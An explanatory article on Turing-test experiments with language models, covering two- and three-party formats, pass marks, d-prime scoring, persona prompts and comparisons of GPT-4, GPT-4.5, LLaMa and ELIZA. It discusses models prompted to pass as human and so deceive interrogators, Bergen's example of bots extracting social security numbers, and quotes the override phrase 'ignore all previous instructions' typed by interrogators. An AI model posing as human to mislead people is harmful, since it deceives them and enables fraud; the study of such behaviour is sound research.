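# How the model, the prompt, live information and the interrogator affect whether an AI passes for human in conversation

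## What it means for an AI to be taken for a human

In the Turing test, a judge converses in text with a hidden partner and then decides whether it is a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Machines did badly at it for decades. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) notes that the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, closed in 2020 without anyone having won its grand prize. Later tests have used large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists whose experiments at UC San Diego supply much of the evidence on this subject, tested such models on nearly two thousand volunteers in their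 2023 study, and other studies have followed. People now often take the machine for a person, though how often depends on many things besides the machine.

### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with a guessing game played by three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and questions both. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, and the woman tries to help the interrogator guess right. Their answers are typewritten so that the interrogator can't judge by voice. At the end, the interrogator must say which is the man and which is the woman. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

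Most later versions drop the man and the woman and ask directly who is human, but they keep the roles. The interrogator asks the questions and gives the verdict. A witness is a hidden partner, human or machine, who tries to come across as human. Turing used the word himself, noting that witnesses may brag about their charms or heroism because the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. In a two-party test, the interrogator judges whether a single witness is human or machine. In a three-party test, the interrogator questions a human and a machine at once and decides which is the human.

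The interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's example questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The respondent declines to write the sonnet, and takes about thirty seconds to give a sum that is off by 100. Turing observed that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine pretending to be a man would instead give itself away by answering too quickly and accurately.

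Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personalised variant of the game, points out that this was a forecast, separate from the criterion for passing. Readers often mistake the figure for the pass mark.

A verdict is one person's belief about one partner after a few minutes of typing. It depends on what that person expects of people and of machines, and a machine can escape detection for reasons that have little to do with how human its writing is. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The text may carry no information about its source, in which case no interrogator could beat chance, or it may carry information that the interrogator fails to use. The study used written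 answers to questions about short stories, which are easier to analyse than live chat. A simple statistical classifier using features such as typos and punctuation could separate GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, so when human judges were wrong about those answers, they had usually missed information that was in the text.

### Deception in the narrow sense

A machine that passes has deceived its interrogator in the sense that the interrogator now falsely believes the partner is a real person. Jones and Bergen (2026) use "deceive" this way in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. This is a much weaker sense than the one applied to people. The standard philosophical account, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises, requires that the deceiver cause the false belief intentionally. Lying is narrower still, because it requires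 a false statement that the speaker does not believe.

A chatbot could pass for a person without making any false statements, for example by only asking questions. It may also falsely claim a home town and a job without deceiving the interrogator about its identity, if the interrogator believes none of it. Ordinary factual errors, or "hallucinations", mislead people about the topic in question, such as history, rather than about the chatbot's identity. They may even help it pass, because some interrogators in the 2026 study took ignorance as a sign of a human.

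Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define deception by its effect, a false belief, because it is disputed whether language models have beliefs or intentions. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for systems that can give true output but give misleading output when instructions or rewards favour it. A model that says it is an AI by default but claims to be human under a prompt seems to fit that description, although the aim came from whoever wrote the prompt. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compares the situation to a person who is given a misleading script and told to read it aloud. The listener may well be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. His experiments use guessing games and simulated stock trading, not Turing tests, but the same reasoning applies to them.

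The most successful prompt in the 2023 study described a young, sassy person who was not "really going to try to convince the interrogator" of anything and would just chat. The prompt did not ask for deception, but some interrogators still believed they were talking to a human.

Even so, researchers use words like "lying" loosely. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the 2026 study, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". That fairly describes the rules, but verdicts record only what interrogators believed, so they cannot establish whether a model intended to deceive. Other definitions that do not require intention add a condition of their own. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour, and it is not obvious that being judged human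 in a game meets that condition.

The narrow belief is enough to do harm. Bergen gives the example of a bot that talks people into handing over their social security numbers. Such a fraud usually works only if the target thinks a person is writing, and the share of conversations in which a machine passes is an estimate of how often targets would think so. The estimate may be low, because people in an experiment know they might be talking to a machine, while most targets of fraud are not looking for one.

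### What an AI witness consists of

Experimenters assemble the witness that an interrogator talks to from a language model and other parts. They can change each part while keeping the rest the same.

The model is the central component, with parameters set during training. It takes in text and scores the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is.

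The model's input begins with the system prompt, a text that the experimenter writes and the interrogator never sees. It may explain the game, describe a character to play, or supply recent news. The conversation history follows, containing everything the two sides have typed so far. It goes back into the model at every turn because the witness has no other record of the chat. The interrogator's messages therefore become part of the model's input, next to the experimenter's instructions, and some interrogators exploit this by typing commands such as "ignore all previous instructions".

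The software around a model also affects whether it passes for human. In a 2023 study, Jones and Bergen built 45 AI witnesses by combining two models with various temperatures and prompts. For each game, the software added a name, a location and a list of spoken languages to the prompt, along with timestamps so that the model could answer questions about the time. The model's speed alone would have revealed it as a machine, so the software also delayed each reply by one second, plus 0.3 seconds per character and a small random amount. A reply of a hundred characters therefore took about half a minute to appear.

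Small choices in the design of a test can affect its result, though it is hard to know how much. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. Their software measured the length of each answer from the human witness and instructed the model to write one of about the same length. This kept differences in length created by the set-up from giving the model away. It may also have made the imitation easier, and they say they cannot tell how much it affected the result.

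### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

None of this machinery is necessary to fool somebody. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed the first chatbot between 1964 and 1966 and named it ELIZA after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady.

Weizenbaum (1966) explained how ELIZA works, partly to dispel the magic. The program scans the user's sentence for keywords and gives priority to the highest-ranked one. Each keyword has templates attached. If the sentence is "It seems that you hate me", one template takes whatever is between "you" and "me" and puts it into a stock reply, "What makes you think I hate you". If ELIZA finds no keyword, it returns a content-free remark or reworks something the user typed earlier. The rules are stored in a script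 separate from the program, so ELIZA had something like a prompt.

ELIZA's best-known script imitates a psychotherapist, a role Weizenbaum chose because a therapist can ask basic questions without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA has almost no information about the world, but its users credit it with background knowledge and insight that they have supplied themselves.

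This tendency to attribute human qualities to a simple program is now called the ELIZA effect, and it underlies one of the oldest objections to the Turing test, that a pass may be a measure of human credulity. The objection has some support, since interrogators in the 2023 study judged ELIZA to be human in 22% of its games. But often they did so because ELIZA did not behave like a modern chatbot, which they expected to be verbose and eager to help, rather than because it seemed to understand them. Some thought the witness was "too bad" to be a current AI. In the 2026 study, one interrogator chose ELIZA over a real person because an AI would surely not be so rude. Most interrogators do recognize ELIZA as a machine, so experimenters now include it as a weak opponent to check that interrogators are paying attention.

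### Four factors, and what a pass rate belongs to

In the introduction to their 2023 paper, Jones and Bergen wrote that one reason to run a Turing test is that it could help to show what contributes to deception. They listed the four factors that organise this subject: how large and capable the model is, how the experimenter prompts it, what supporting equipment it has (such as a feed of current information), and how practised and skilful the interrogator is.

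The study was exploratory, and this was an agenda rather than a finding. It compared models and prompts, and it recorded how much interrogators knew about language models and how many games they had played. But every prompt contained news from after the model's training, so the experiment could not show what the news contributed. Segersven and Henttonen name a different set of four components: the model's competence in the particular domain, the prompt, the markers by which members of a community recognise each other, and how well the judges understand what AI can do. Their list leaves out live information, and half of it concerns the human side. They had reason to stress that side. They had expected Finnish judges to catch the model, but the judges did no better than chance, partly because many of them took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author.

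On either list, "this model passes the Turing test" is an incomplete claim. A rate applies only to a particular model with a particular prompt and information, questioned by particular people in a particular format. This is easy to overlook. *Who are you?* illustrates how strongly results depend on the prompt by comparing GPT-4.5's best result with GPT-4's. But the models differ, and only one competed directly against a human witness, so the prompt is just one of several possible explanations for the gap.

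The effect of the prompt is clearer when the model is kept fixed. In their 2026 study, Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since deprecated, with two prompts in five-minute three-party games. Both prompts explained the game and supplied recent news, but one also described a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it.

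## Choosing the test format and the score

Those two figures are win rates from a three-party test, so they can't be compared with the pass rates that most other experiments report. In a three-party test, a machine that nobody can tell from a person wins about half its games, because the interrogator has to pick one of the two witnesses. In a two-party test, the same machine could pass in 30% or 80% of its games, depending on how willing interrogators are to call anyone human. Someone planning a Turing test therefore needs to choose the format and the score before the models.

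### One witness or two

An interrogator with a single witness can compare its answers only with their own idea of how people and machines write. With two witnesses, the interrogator can ask both the same question and compare their answers directly. Jones and Bergen give this as one reason to expect the three-party format to be harder for machines.

Their other reason is that interrogators in a two-party test have to guess the base rate (the share of witnesses who are human) and may guess badly, whereas in a three-party test they know that exactly one of the two witnesses is human. Someone who suspects that hardly anybody else is online will call almost every witness a machine, whatever the witness writes. Jones and Bergen noticed a general bias towards "AI" verdicts in their 2023 game, and suspected either this assumption or a strong dislike of being fooled as the cause.

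The two-party test is easier to run, since a game with a machine needs only one person online. The machine's score also doesn't depend on which person it is compared with, whereas in a three-party test a machine can win because the real person was curt or typed something odd.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested the same very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in both formats, and believed they were the first to do so. When the model had no persona prompt, participants gave the right verdict in 28 of 41 single chats and 27 of 29 paired chats. When it had one, they were right in 18 of 41 single chats and 22 of 31 paired chats. The chi-squared values in the paper do not match these counts, but both differences between formats are still significant when recalculated from the counts (p is about 0.01 without the persona and 0.02 with it).

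It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the second witness, because the paired chats also lasted five minutes instead of two, and their participants had to pass a short quiz and could earn a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict. The scores also measure different things. Every partner in the single chats was a machine, so a participant could have scored 100% by answering "AI" without reading a word, whereas guessing without reading in the paired chats would have scored about 50%.

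Machines did poorly in other early three-party tests. Jones and Bergen cite experiments with older models in which interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that GPT-4-Turbo failed a three-player test with no time limit. Some of this evidence is thin, such as an experiment by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría, described by Rahimov and colleagues, that had only ten games. Interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of them.

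### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen have used both formats. Their first experiment was a two-party game on a public website, with unpaid players recruited through social media. The software matched each player in a waiting room at random with a person or a machine. If the match was a person, it also assigned the roles of interrogator and witness at random. Before a game with a machine, it made the player wait for the average time taken by the last five human matches, so that a quick start would not reveal the machine. The interrogator wrote first, the two sides took turns, and messages were limited to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the interrogator gave a verdict and a confidence rating, and then learned the witness's identity.

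1,979 people completed 6,845 games. Jones and Bergen discarded 2,104 games in which the interrogator had met a machine in each of the previous three rounds, because those players had come to expect one. They also discarded 11 in which the interrogator knew the human witness. That left 4,730 games, of which only 793 had a human witness. Almost half the participants played just once.

The software gave more games to the AI witnesses that were doing well, based on their successes and failures weighted by the interrogators' confidence, but still tried the others occasionally. This is an efficient way to search for a good prompt, but it leaves the poor performers with unreliable scores. One GPT-3.5 witness played only 21 games, while the best combination of GPT-4 and a prompt played 855 and passed in 49.7% of them. Human witnesses passed in 66% of their games.

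A prompt that comes top in a search like this may have done so partly by luck. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, therefore tested a lightly edited version of the winner on new people, in a randomised trial with hypotheses registered in advance. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. One group served as human witnesses, and the software randomly assigned everyone else to question a human, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA.

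Each participant played one game, so practice and earlier opponents could not affect the verdict. After exclusions, 402 interrogators remained, 100 or 101 for each type of witness. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. The prompt's success in the public game was evidently not due to chance, although GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 no longer differed reliably.

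For the three-party study, published in PNAS in May 2026, Jones and Bergen tried seven models and five prompts and kept the best. They then ran the experiment on 126 psychology undergraduates, who received course credit, and repeated it with 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, in random order. The interrogator saw the two conversations on a split screen and had up to five minutes for both. Participants received no feedback between rounds.

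Over the four rounds as interrogator, each participant faced four machine opponents. Two were GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, both with the persona prompt. A third was one of these two models with a minimal prompt, and the fourth was a weak baseline, either ELIZA or GPT-4o with a minimal prompt.

The analysis covers 1,023 games, 447 from the students (445 in the methods section) and 576 from the Prolific workers. The median conversation had only eight messages. LLaMa won 56% of its games with the persona prompt, less than GPT-4.5, and 38% with the minimal prompt, about the same as GPT-4.5. GPT-4o won 21% and ELIZA 23%. The students were harder to fool than the Prolific workers. Most of this evidence is older than its publication date, since a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, appeared in March 2025.

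Five minutes may be too short, especially with two conversations to manage. There was some evidence of this, as interrogators who spent longer on a game against LLaMa were more often right. But they could stop whenever they liked, so the ones who took longer may have been more careful. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a replication with 205 new Prolific participants in which every game lasted exactly 15 minutes. Each person played four rounds, two in each role. GPT-5 replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5, and both it and LLaMa used the persona prompt.

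Across 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation, GPT-5 won 59% (89 of 150), LLaMa won 56% (84 of 151) and ELIZA won 17% (16 of 95). The fall from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% is weak evidence about the effect of time, because the model changed too. LLaMa is a cleaner comparison. It had won 65% of its five-minute games against Prolific workers, and the drop to 56% could be chance (p is about 0.11). The extra ten minutes may have helped interrogators a little, but they still mistook GPT-5 and LLaMa for the human in more than half of those models' games.

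### Games in which everyone is a judge

All four experiments separate the interrogator from the witness, but the largest test of this kind did not. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game from AI21 Labs that attracted more than 1.5 million users and 10 million conversations in its first month. Two strangers, or a stranger and a bot, chatted for two minutes, with at most 20 seconds and 100 characters for each message. Each side usually sent four or five messages. Players then guessed whether their partner was a human or a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall, 73% when the partner was human and 60% when it was a bot. These three rates imply that bots made up a little under 40% of the partners.

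No player was assigned the role of witness, so nobody had to try to seem human. Some players spent the two minutes defending their own humanity instead of asking questions. Others pretended to be bots for fun, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages. AI21 Labs had partly foreseen this and did not tell players what their partners had guessed, to avoid rewarding a good impression of a bot. The impressions still lower the rate at which real people pass, which makes a bot look better by comparison. They also make a bot's nonsense less likely to give it away, because players sometimes took a senseless message for a human imitating a bot.

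*The Turing Game* (Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller variant, with two people and a chatbot in one conversation. The people try to identify each other while the chatbot tries to pass as human.

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) took this further by making the roles fully symmetric. A program assigned 17 people and 19 agents built on language models to rooms of four, where they chatted as a group for three minutes under the names A, B, C and D. Then everyone, machines included, had to say which of the others were human. No one knew in advance how many humans to expect, so the format lacks the known base rate of the three-party test. Participants who talk more also supply more of the evidence, and the machines sent about three and a half times as many messages each as the humans did. The people's accuracy was 0.721 and the machines'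 was 0.469, though it is not clear what these numbers count.

### Where to set the pass mark

If Turing's forecast is read as a pass mark, a machine must fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, made headlines in 2014 by passing that mark, convincing 33% of the judges at a competition at the Royal Society in London. Critics replied, as Jannai and colleagues recount, that judges would forgive a young foreigner's bad grammar and gaps in knowledge. Jones and Bergen consider the 30% mark arbitrary. It is also too low, since ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, nearly met it in their later results, winning 27% of its three-party games against the Prolific workers.

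The usual alternative is a threshold of 50%, on the grounds that interrogators who are right only half the time are doing no better than chance. This makes good sense in a three-party test but is less secure in a two-party test, where a machine could reach 50% because interrogators were just guessing, for instance if it said nothing.

A third standard is parity, which requires interrogators to judge the machine human as often as they judge real people human. In a two-party test, this can be much harder than reaching 50%. In the 2024 trial, interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 met the 50% standard but fell short of parity. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017). In a three-party test, the two standards are the same, because the interrogator picks either the machine or the person as the human, and each is picked half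 the time if they are equally convincing.

Human witnesses fail to pass more often than one might expect. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators become more suspicious as machines improve, and some of that suspicion falls on real people. The human baseline therefore depends on what the public currently believes about AI. It also depends on how hard the human witnesses try to seem human. Some witnesses in the public game acted like machines for fun, which would have made it easier for an AI to match the human pass rate.

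Parity is also arguably unfair to machines, since they have to deceive while people need only be honest. Turing's original game avoids this by having the man and the machine both pretend to be a woman. *A Rigorous Turing Test* includes such a game, with a man imitating a woman, alongside its test of the computer. But Jones and Bergen point out that an interrogator trying to identify a woman may not know that a machine could be present, and so won't ask the questions that would expose one.

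A machine can also do better than parity. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine can at best be indistinguishable from a person, so an experiment must have gone wrong if its interrogators are right less than half the time. They direct this objection at the 2024 trial, where it fails because an interrogator who called every witness human would be wrong about every machine. The objection has more force against GPT-4.5's 73% in the three-party study. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem in a chat. Interrogators choose the witness who best fits their expectations, and a machine can fit those expectations better than the average participant does. Jones and Bergen concede that a model that wins 73% of its games is not, strictly speaking, indistinguishable from a person.

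### Claiming success from a null result

Both the 50% standard and parity raise a statistical problem. Saying that interrogators "could not tell the difference" means only that the experiment did not find one, and an experiment with bored participants, confusing instructions or too few games would not find one either.

Jones and Bergen use ELIZA to check whether a pass rate near 50% could be due to inattentive interrogators or a set-up that hid the relevant evidence, since in either case ELIZA would also score about 50%. Before running the 2024 trial, they committed to counting GPT-4 as passing only if ELIZA's pass rate was significantly below 50% and GPT-4's was not. ELIZA's rate was 22%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 31%, while GPT-4's interval ran from 44% to 63%. Interrogators who judged GPT-4 to be human reported an average confidence of 73%, higher than one would expect if they were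 guessing at random.

But ELIZA is easy to catch, so the check shows only that the experiment could detect a gap of almost 30 percentage points, not a gap of five. In the three-party study, LLaMa with the persona prompt won 49 of its 108 games against the students, or 45%. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because it is not significantly below half. An approximate 95% interval runs from 36% to 55%, so the students may have been guessing, or they may have had a real ability to spot LLaMa that 108 games were too few to confirm.

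Interrogators picked ELIZA over a real person in almost a quarter of games, which Rahimov and colleagues consider a sign of a poor test. That criticism seems too harsh, since some interrogators picked ELIZA because it did not sound like a modern AI. ELIZA's win rate was lower in the 15-minute games, where interrogators had more time to think.

A result significantly above 50% avoids the problem, because it is a positive finding that random guessing would not produce. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt achieved this among both the students and the Prolific workers. GPT-5's 59% in the longer games is borderline, with a p-value of 0.05 after correction for multiple tests.

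### Telling poor discrimination from a leaning towards "human"

A pass rate reflects both how well interrogators can distinguish people from machines and how willing they are to answer "human" when in doubt. The measure d-prime (d′), from signal detection theory, separates the two.

Suppose each conversation leaves the interrogator with an overall impression of how human the witness seemed. Impressions of human witnesses vary from game to game and form a bell curve. Impressions of machines form another, usually centred lower. The interrogator answers "human" whenever the impression is above some cut-off, which is lower for trusting interrogators than for suspicious ones. Moving the cut-off changes the pass rates of people and machines together, but not the distance between the two curves, which is called d′ when measured in standard deviations.

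To calculate it, we need a function called z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. In a two-party test,

d′ = z(pass rate of humans) − z(pass rate of the machine).

For GPT-4 in the 2024 trial, d′ is z(0.67) − z(0.54) = 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34. For ELIZA it is z(0.67) − z(0.22) = 0.44 + 0.77 = 1.21. A d′ of zero would mean interrogators could not tell the machine from a person. By this measure, they were much worse at spotting GPT-4 than at spotting ELIZA. If half the witnesses had been human and half GPT-4, the same rates would have made interrogators right about 56% of the time. The title of the 2024 paper is therefore a little too strong, because interrogators could distinguish GPT-4 from people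 slightly. GPT-4 still passed in more than half its games because they leaned towards answering "human".

The average of the same two z values measures the leaning. For humans and GPT-4 in the 2024 trial, it is (0.44 + 0.10)/2, or 0.27. Zero would mean no leaning, and a positive value means a leaning towards "human".

Moving the cut-off can change the result substantially even if ELIZA's d′ stays at 1.21. Suspicious interrogators who accept only half of the real people as human would judge ELIZA human in 11% of games, while trusting interrogators who accept 90% would do so in 53%. ELIZA would meet the 50% standard with the trusting group, although both groups are equally good at telling it from a real person.

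Jones and Bergen calculated d′ for individual interrogators in their 2023 study. An interrogator who has caught every machine has a rate of 100%, and z(1) is infinite, so Jones and Bergen added 0.5 to the number of successes and 1 to the number of attempts. Three machines caught out of three becomes 3.5 out of 4.

A three-party test needs a different formula. The interrogator now has two impressions and picks the witness with the higher one, so what matters is the difference between them. The difference between two independent impressions varies more than either does alone, by a factor of √2. The formula is therefore

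d′ = √2 × z(accuracy),

where accuracy is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the real human. ELIZA won 23% of its five-minute games, so accuracy against it was 77%, and d′ is √2 × 0.74, or about 1.04. The formula assumes that the impressions are independent and equally variable, and that interrogators do not favour one side of the screen.

ELIZA's results offer a rough check on whether the two formulas agree. Its d′ of 1.21 in the two-party trial predicts that interrogators in a three-party test would be right 80% of the time and that ELIZA would win 20% of its games. It won 23% of the five-minute games and 17% of the 15-minute ones. The participants were different, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that a second witness makes interrogators more accurate mainly by giving them more evidence for each verdict. With the same d′ and no leaning toward either verdict,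 they would be right only 73% of the time in a two-party test with equal numbers of people and machines.

The table below applies the formulas to the published rates.

| Experiment | Machine | Humans judged human | Machine judged human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public game, 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 66% | 49.7% | 0.42 |
| Public game, 2023 | ELIZA | 66% | 22% | 1.18 |
| Randomised trial, 2024 | GPT-4 | 67% | 54% | 0.34 |
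| Randomised trial, 2024 | ELIZA | 67% | 22% | 1.21 |
| Human or Not, 2023 | All bots | 73% | 40% | 0.87 |
| Three-party, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, persona | 27% | 73% | −0.87 |
| Three-party, 5 minutes | LLaMa, persona | 44% | 56% | −0.21 |
| Three-party, 5 minutes | ELIZA | 77% | 23% | 1.04 |
| Three-party, 15 minutes | GPT-5, persona | 41% | 59% | −0.32 |
| Three-party, 15 minutes | LLaMa, persona | 44% | 56% | −0.21 |
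| Three-party, 15 minutes | ELIZA | 83% | 17% | 1.35 |

The negative values mean that the machine seemed more human than the people did. GPT-4.5's −0.87 is as far from zero as the figure for Human or Not, so interrogators were responding to a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Players of Human or Not accepted 73% of humans and only 40% of bots, so they were discriminating fairly well, although Jannai and colleagues describe their 60% accuracy against bots as "not much higher than chance". These figures pool many bots and many players with different cut-offs, which tends to make d′ look smaller than it is for a typical player.

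The Turing Hotel shows that accuracy can mislead in the same way as a pass rate. Di Maio and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.721, which would be remarkable under the scoring rule they describe. They write that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else, so guessing would succeed one time in eight. However, their precision of 0.500 and recall of 0.658 suggest that they scored each partner separately. If so, half of the partners that people labelled human were human, and people found about 66% of the humans. These numbers fit an accuracy of 0.721 only if about 28% of the partners were human, and then a participant who always answered "machine" would also have been right 72% of the time. In that case, people judged about 25% of the machines to be human, and d′ is about 1.07, close to the values for ELIZA in San Diego.

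## Varying the model: size, generation and training

An experimenter can change the model and keep everything else the same. People usually expect bigger models to pass more often, but the San Diego results can't show what scale contributed. In *HAL*, a paper on training models to seem human, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) take these results to suggest that scale can help. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, while "smaller baselines performed far worse". But GPT-4o, the only language model among those baselines, played without a persona prompt, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model.

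### What "bigger" can mean

A model that people call bigger than its predecessor usually has more parameters, is more capable and has had different post-training. Capability here means performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and it depends on training data as well as size.

Post-training begins after a model has learned to continue text. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then rewards it for the kinds of answer people rate highly. The resulting assistant is helpful but has a recognisable manner. It is polite, thorough and careful not to offend.

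These differences may not all move the pass rate in the same direction. A more capable model may be better at staying in character, but it also has more knowledge than a person would and has to hide some of it to pass. In the three-party study, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were unusually accurate when they picked a witness as the human because the witness didn't know something.

Isolating the effect of size would require one model family in several sizes, all trained the same way. It would also require equal effort on the prompt for each size, because a prompt refined on one model may suit that model best. Closed models don't allow this comparison. Jones and Bergen list the lack of information about how OpenAI built and trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a limitation of their 2023 study. Prompts are rarely neutral either. The persona prompt in the three-party study was chosen in a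 trial run partly because it worked well with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa.

No published Turing test with human interrogators appears to meet these conditions. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), whose witnesses included a version of GPT-3 called Curie, lists model size, training on conversations and a memory of earlier exchanges as important factors. This conclusion is based on how detection changed as chats grew longer, which is weak evidence about the effect of size by itself.

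Meta publishes the sizes of its Llama 3 models, which allows a rough comparison. The one-billion-parameter Llama that Rahimov and colleagues tested, given a persona prompt, won 9 of its 31 paired chats (29%). The 405-billion-parameter Llama won 56% of its five-minute games in San Diego. We would expect this difference if size helps. But the prompts were different, and Rahimov's participants may have tried harder because they could earn a bonus.

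### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

The 2023 public game used the same four prompts with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Jones and Bergen identify the prompts by random codenames. Dragon, the one that did best, describes a sassy young person.

| Prompt | GPT-4 pass rate | Games | GPT-3.5 pass rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | 50% | 855 | 14% | 28 |
| November | 31% | 446 | 20% | 79 |
| Juliet | 24% | 68 | 14% | 21 |
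| Victor | 17% | 35 | 5% | 21 |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with every prompt, but GPT-3.5 played so few games that only the Dragon result is clear by itself. With Victor, GPT-3.5 passed just once. A combined test of the three prompts other than Dragon still favours GPT-4 (p ≈ 0.02).

These p-values are probably too favourable to GPT-4, because the software gave fewer games to witnesses that were losing. A witness that was unlucky early on seldom played enough games to recover, so the poor performers' scores are likely to be too low as well as imprecise.

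Before running the 2024 trial, Jones and Bergen predicted that GPT-4 would again beat GPT-3.5. GPT-4 passed in 54% of 100 games and GPT-3.5 in 50% of 101, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). The models may still have differed, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in GPT-3.5's favour to 18 points in GPT-4's. The gaps for November, Juliet and Victor in the earlier experiment, all between 9 and 12 points, fall within that interval. The experiments conflict only over Dragon, where the gap had been 35 points.

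### Why GPT-3.5 rose from 14% to 50%

The trial used a slightly modified Dragon prompt, with updated news and a statement that the model was a worker on Prolific. GPT-4's pass rate hardly changed, but GPT-3.5's more than tripled.

The small number of games is part of the explanation. GPT-3.5 passed in 4 of its 28 Dragon games, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 6% to 31% for its true rate, still well below 50%. If the 28 games were an ordinary random sample, a difference this large from the trial would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. But the software didn't assign games in a way that produced such a sample, so luck may have played a larger part than that figure suggests.

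Repeated play is a less likely explanation. Interrogators in the public game became more accurate with practice, whereas each participant in the trial played once, and the analysis excluded anyone who had used the website before. But 19 of GPT-3.5's 28 Dragon games were against first-time interrogators, and it passed in only 3 of those (16%).

The Prolific workers in the trial may have been slightly more willing to answer "human" than the people who came to the public study from social media, but this can't account for the rise in how often GPT-3.5 was judged human, from 16% to 50%. Interrogators who were easier to fool should have helped the other witnesses too, but those gained much less. In the fairest comparison, between first games in the public study and the trial, real people went from 63% to 67%, GPT-4 from 51% to 54%, and ELIZA from 15% to 22%. Whatever changed must have affected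 GPT-3.5 in particular.

The most likely candidate is the model itself. OpenAI applied the name "GPT-3.5" to a series of versions, and the trial used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, from January 2024. The 2023 paper doesn't specify its version, but the news in its published prompt stops in early November 2023, so the public game probably used an older one. The trial's version of GPT-4 dated from June 2023, so both experiments could have used it. An update to GPT-3.5 but not to GPT-4 would produce the pattern that Jones and Bergen found.

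Jones and Bergen also released their witnesses in batches and improved the software as the public game went on. The original version gave the model no home town or languages and stated all times in UTC, the international standard time, which an interrogator in California could easily have noticed. GPT-3.5 may have played some of its few games with this version, though the paper doesn't say when it played.

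The best explanation seems to be a newer version of GPT-3.5 combined with bad luck in the original 28 games, but nobody has tested this by running the old and new versions side by side. In any case, Dragon's 35-point gap is a poor estimate of the difference between the two generations, and around ten points fits both experiments better.

### GPT-4o with and without a persona

In the three-party study, Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4o only the minimal prompt, which told it to convince the interrogator that it was human. UC San Diego's article on the study puts GPT-4o's 21% beside GPT-4.5's 73% and wrongly states that every language model received a persona prompt.

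With that same prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36% of the time and LLaMa 38%. The gap between the two OpenAI models is therefore about 15 points when the prompts match, rather than the 52 in the article's comparison. Chance alone would still be unlikely to produce a 15-point gap if the two groups of participants are pooled (p is about 0.01). GPT-4.5 seems to have been somewhat better than GPT-4o at working out how to appear human from minimal instructions, but it wasn't very good at it, and its win rate wasn't reliably higher than ELIZA's in either group.

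The three-party study did not test GPT-4o with a persona, but a two-party experiment did. In the version of the randomised trial published in 2025, Jones, Bergen and two co-authors repeated the experiment with undergraduates, giving GPT-4o the same persona prompt that GPT-4 had used. GPT-4o passed as human in 77% of its games, and real people did in 71% of theirs.

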